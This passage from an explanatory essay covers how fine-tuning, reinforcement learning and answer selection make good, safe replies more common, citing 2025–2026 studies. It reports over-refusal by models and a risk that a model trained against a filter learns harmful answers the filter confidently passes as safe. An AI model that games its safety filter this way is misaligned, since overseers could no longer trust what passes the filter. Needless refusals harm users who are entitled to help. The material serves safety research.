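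Designers could also penalize plans that differ too much from familiar ones. The planner would then exploit fewer errors in its cost function, but it would find fewer of the good actions that no trained policy proposes.

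## What does fine-tuning change, and when does it meet the same limit?

Fine-tuning raises p, the probability that one sample is a good answer, by changing the model's weights. It can use demonstrations, which supply good answers from outside the model. Reinforcement learning instead relies mostly on answers the model samples during training, so when p is small it can run short of good ones, as best-of-N does.

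### Demonstrations bring in answers from outside

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example answer, even if the model would never have written that answer itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gives each whole answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and that only one answer is good, with probability p. Training on a demonstration of the good answer raises its score at a rate of 1 − p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the good answer and 0 for the rest raises it at an average rate of only p(1 − p), because the model first has to sample that answer. The effect of the demonstration is therefore 1/p times as strong, which is 1,000 times in the frightened user's case, where p is 0.001.

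The demonstrations can come from people or from a stronger model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 7B mathematics model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved more problems than it had before that training, however many attempts it was allowed.

A model can also write its own demonstrations with the help of a longer prompt. In an earlier example, three sample replies in the prompt raised p for the frightened user from 0.001 to 0.3. The hospital could sample answers with that prompt, keep the good ones, and train the model to give them without the sample replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method at OpenAI. Developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, record the model's reasoning and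 answer, discard unsafe answers, and train the model to produce the rest from the original prompt alone.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning models of several sizes to teach smaller or older models to reason about safety policies. When the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, a student with 14 billion parameters lost 48% to 57% of its score on tests of general ability. Larger teachers caused smaller losses, but they did not reliably produce safer students.

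### Reinforcement learning needs good samples

A common fine-tuning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. It then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other, the model learns nothing from a group with no good answer, because every score is the same.

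With p = 0.001, about 94% of groups of 64 contain no good answer, as do over 99% of groups of eight. With p = 0.1, only 43% of groups of eight contain none. A graded reward avoids ties, but the model can still learn only from what it samples. It might learn to produce package-insert prose instead of dangerous advice without ever sampling the answer the user needs.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that this limit applies to more than one training method. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least about

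min(C, e^(R/β))

samples, where R is the highest possible reward, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and C is the sequence-level coverage, which is 1/p if the best policy is the starting model restricted to good answers. Their proof covers a simple class of models, but it allows the algorithm to sample from any model in that class, including partly trained ones.

The number of judgments can be much smaller than the number of samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning may need a judgment for nearly every sample, but methods that seek out informative answers can work with a number of judgments that does not depend on C. That would matter to the hospital, since a pharmacist's time costs far more than generating a draft. Foster and colleagues also show that, under extra assumptions about the model, exploring step by step can replace the coverage of whole answers with the coverage of single tokens.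 Checking partial answers can bring the same reduction.

So training meets the same limit as selection, but it does so once, and selection meets it again for every answer.

The second term in the bound, e^(R/β), comes from the KL penalty. With a reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for others, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^(1/β). If p starts at 0.001 and β is 0.1, perfect training raises p to about 96%. If β is 0.2, it raises p only to 13%. More compute will not help, because giving good answers more often would increase the penalty more than the reward.

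### How repeated rounds raise p

Developers can get around a strong penalty by training in rounds and measuring the KL divergence from the latest model each time. Suppose β is 0.5, so that one round multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 7.4. If each round reaches its optimum, four rounds change p as follows:

| Round | p before | p after | Draws needed for 100 good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
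| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 13,600 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 29% | 1,900 |
| 4 | 29% | 75% | 350 |

Nearly all the sampling happens in the first round. Finding 400 good answers this way takes about 116,000 draws, compared with 400,000 from the original model. But the first round still has to produce some good answers, and if p were one in a trillion it would produce none.

Training on easier tasks first can help when the agent rarely succeeds. An agent that needs ten good actions in a row, with a 0.2 chance of each, succeeds about once in ten million attempts. On a three-step version of the task, it succeeds once in 125. If practice on short tasks raised its chance of each good action to 0.5, it would succeed on the ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, often enough to learn from. This works only if the skill carries over from short tasks to long ones.

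*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports this kind of progress in a controlled experiment. The researchers pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems had solutions too long for the model's 256-token limit, so the model usually needed to combine several rules into one step. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve the hard problems reliably within 16 attempts.

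The model first became better at applying single rules. It began to combine them only later, and then reused the combinations on new problems. The training mix helped, because 60% of the problems had solutions within the limit.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. It improved faster at first and then stalled. An attempt can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and the model learns to imitate that step too. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so a step that appears more often in them than in successful ones becomes less likely. For the hospital, rejection fine-tuning would train the model to copy everything in an approved reply, while GRPO would also teach it which parts of that reply tend to appear in rejected ones.

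### When training pays for itself

Suppose tuning raises p from 0.001 to 0.5. With a perfect judge, each good answer then takes 2 draws on average instead of 1,000, a saving of 998. If the training run costs as much as 100 million draws, it pays for itself after about 100,000 answers. In general, a run that costs T draws and raises p from p₀ to p₁ breaks even after

T / (1/p₀ − 1/p₁)

answers. For the same run, the result depends heavily on the starting point:

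| p before | p after | Draws saved per answer | Answers to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 998 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 98 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 8 | 12.5 million |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 75 million |

An operator should therefore try a better prompt first. If adding three sample replies to the prompt raises p to 0.3, most of the possible reduction in compute has already been achieved, and a large training run may never save as much compute as it uses.

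The number of queries matters just as much. A national chatbot that receives a million questions like the frightened user's every day would break even on fine-tuning in under three hours, while a hospital that receives 50 a day would need more than five years. If the hospital also changed its rules every month and retrained each time, each run would have to break even within about 1,500 answers, which is far too few, though the hospital could still change its judge in an afternoon.

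Many runs are far smaller than 100 million draws. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on about 63,000 samples, eight short answers to each of 7,880 prompts. If each sample, including scoring and training, took as much compute as four draws, that run would use the compute of about 250,000 draws. At the savings in the first row of the table, it would recover that compute after about 250 answers. But with p = 0.001, those 63,000 samples would contain only about 63 good answers. Small runs work when good answers are already fairly common, but they also save the least compute per answer in that case.

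The calculation leaves out the judge's mistakes, which strengthen the case for tuning. If tuning raises p from 0.001 to 0.5, the share of good answers among those the hospital's judge accepts rises from about 9% to about 99%, even if the judge doesn't improve. This could be a reason to tune even for an operator with few queries and unlimited compute.

### Does reinforcement learning add behavior or concentrate it?

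Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, given 128 attempts per problem, a pretrained 32B model solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version.

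In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind a pretrained model's correct answers to 25 hard problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that this training makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no new ones.

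If that is right, a good enough sampler might make the training unnecessary. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, made a frozen model's likely answers even likelier by sampling in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. An answer twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable. The method needs no judge. The system writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. It repeats this many times as the answer grows.

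With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this sampling method raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that GRPO reached. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, it scored 57.3% to GRPO's 53.7%. It generated almost nine times as many tokens per answer. Karan and Du estimate that sampling this way for a whole set of problems takes about as much computation as generating the samples for one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size. The sampler has to repeat that computation for each new set.

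The result did not hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same sampler in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The sampler did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. Reinforcement learning raised a 4B model's accuracy on 120 of these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

To find the source of that gain, Zhang and colleagues let the pretrained model write but substituted the tuned model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just forcing the pretrained model to open with "Alright", as the tuned model usually does, recovered about a third of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the tuned model's tendency to check its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%. No simple rule reproduced what the tuned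 model had learned about where to make such choices.

The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with about 61% for either model alone. A system can therefore keep the tuned model's better choices without losing variety, though this requires running two models.

Other recent results mostly favor concentration:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. A much longer run did produce a modest real gain in reasoning.
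- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training mainly chose among reasoning patterns from pretraining, and observed no new ones.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a tuned model solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its starting model solved 20. The developers canceled a longer run as a result. They caution that 30 problems is a small test, and that they had not tried recipes with many more steps, more varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model.

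Those resets are the repeated rounds described above, so the untested recipes are the most likely to raise a very small p. An experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues suggests that they can. The researchers also report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect premise 4, the claim that fine-tuning makes good answers common. If training raises p, the probability of a good answer, from 0.001 to 0.5, it has only made more frequent what the base policy could already produce, since 1,000 attempts would probably have turned up a good answer anyway. Good answers have still become common, which is all the premise needs. The dispute matters when p is so small that no realistic number of attempts finds a good answer. Demonstrations or easier intermediate tasks are then the most plausible ways to start training.

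### How far this carries over to safety

Mathematics is well suited to sampling because a program can check the final answer almost perfectly. If a pretrained model gets the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, the program can pick it out. No such check exists for a reply to a frightened person, so a fallible judge has to choose, and it may pass over a good reply in the batch.

Sharpening a model's own preferences is also riskier here. Karan and Du's sampler works when the model assigns correct answers higher probability than wrong ones. If a typical good reply to the frightened user is a tenth as probable as a typical bad one, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it a ten-thousandth as probable. The model needs outside information about which replies are good, such as a reward model, a prompt or demonstrations.

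Consistency counts for more, too. A mathematician can discard 255 failed proofs, but a patient reads one reply. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, measured both sides of this trade on tasks in which models act as agents, such as shopping on a simulated website. They ran a 31B Gemma model 128 times on each shopping task, before and after its developers tuned it:

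| Outcome over 128 attempts | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44% |

Tuning made the model dependable on a quarter of the tasks, but it also made the model useless on many more tasks than before. Across 14 pairs of models and three sets of tasks, tuning reduced the benefit of extra attempts in 36 of 42 cases. The comparison may be unfair to the tuned models, because Oh and colleagues turned off those models' extended reasoning.

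If safety tuning has the same effect, the "sometimes" row matters most. Without a filter, a prompt that gets a safe reply in 90% of samples is still a hazard, so tuning that makes every reply safe is a large gain. But on prompts that move to "never", a filter added afterward has no safe reply to select. Oh and colleagues reduced the loss by sampling less randomly on easy prompts during training and more randomly on hard ones, which gives rare successes more chance to appear.

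### Rewarding good answers, not only permitted ones

After fine-tuning, a model often does whatever the reward favored. If the reward was highest for refusing anything suspicious, the model will refuse often. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 worked out a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

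For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what training rewards. One model scores how safe the answer is, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, h × s. An answer can earn a high h without doing what the user asked, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safe alternative. Some invented scores show how this works:

| Answer to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
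|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under this reward, helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal gets almost no reward. This is close to this argument's definition of a good answer, though honesty is not scored separately. The last row shows a weakness, since a small violation can still get a higher reward than a fully safe answer.

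Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one with the new reward. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new-reward model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and found the new-reward model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also made milder mistakes than o3. When asked about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many other ways.

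OpenAI tested its own models here, and automated graders produced many of the results. However, the human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, still preferred the new approach. An operator without access to the weights might get part of the benefit by steering activations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes one such method, which keeps the model's refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

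### Training a model for the filter it will face

Most deployed systems have both a tuned model and a filter, and the two can work badly together. Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered. Ball and Haupt argue that this pushes its answers to where they barely pass the filter. Filters make the most mistakes near the cutoff, both blocking good answers and passing bad ones.

Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers that the filter can classify with confidence. If t is the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, and u is a reward model's score for helpfulness, the reward is

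u + |t − 0.5|

The second term is largest when t is near 0 or 1, so it rewards plainly unsafe answers as much as plainly safe ones. This makes sense only if the filter is always there to catch the unsafe answers.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the whole system's average harm score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness stayed about the same, at 2.75 compared with 2.72. Harm also fell for the three other models, and helpfulness rose slightly for two of them. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores, and each result comes from a single training run.

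The results depend heavily on the filter and the reward. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything. When Ball and Haupt used a filter with 2 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, harm fell a great deal, but helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. They also warn that the model could learn to produce harmful answers that the filter confidently mistakes for safe ones. The hospital's judge would then accept more than 1% of bad answers, and some of the improvement from a higher p would disappear.

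Ball and Haupt did not test what happens when an operator replaces the filter after training. Tuning a model closely to one filter may make that filter harder to replace. For example, a model that learned to write plainly unsafe answers because its filter caught them would be dangerous behind a filter that missed them.

### Selecting among a tuned model's answers

Tuning can fail in ways that a separate judge would not. It can miss cases unlike its training data, as Safe RLHF did on jailbreak prompts. Later training can also undo it. If the hospital trains the same model to schedule appointments, that training changes the same weights, and nothing protects the old safety behavior unless the new data or objective includes it. That training doesn't change the judge, though the judge may be less accurate on the new model's answers.

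Some unsafe behavior also survives tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on safety reasoning from seven teachers, then sampled eight answers to each of many harmful prompts. For many prompts that produced an unsafe answer on one attempt, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers also resembled the original model's behavior more closely, and the tuned model's internal activations on them were more similar to the original model's. This suggests that the tuned model was reverting to its original behavior.

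They used this similarity to select answers. The system draws eight answers, runs each through both the tuned and the original model, and returns the one on which the two models' activations differ most. This lowered the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 28% to 35% on three safety tests. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, selection still lowered the rate by 22% to 48%. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident instead made safety worse.

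Tuning had made this selection practical with only a few samples. If the probability p that a draw is safe is above 0.5, eight draws contain at least one safe answer more than 99% of the time, so even a rough judge almost always has a safe answer to choose.

The selection also reduced scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%, probably because answers unlike the original model's are sometimes worse. It hardly helped models that had received only ordinary instruction training. It added little protection against an attacker who kept revising the request after each refusal. For a 7B model, safety tuning alone cut the success rate of such attacks from 68% to 18%, and adding selection left it at 18%.
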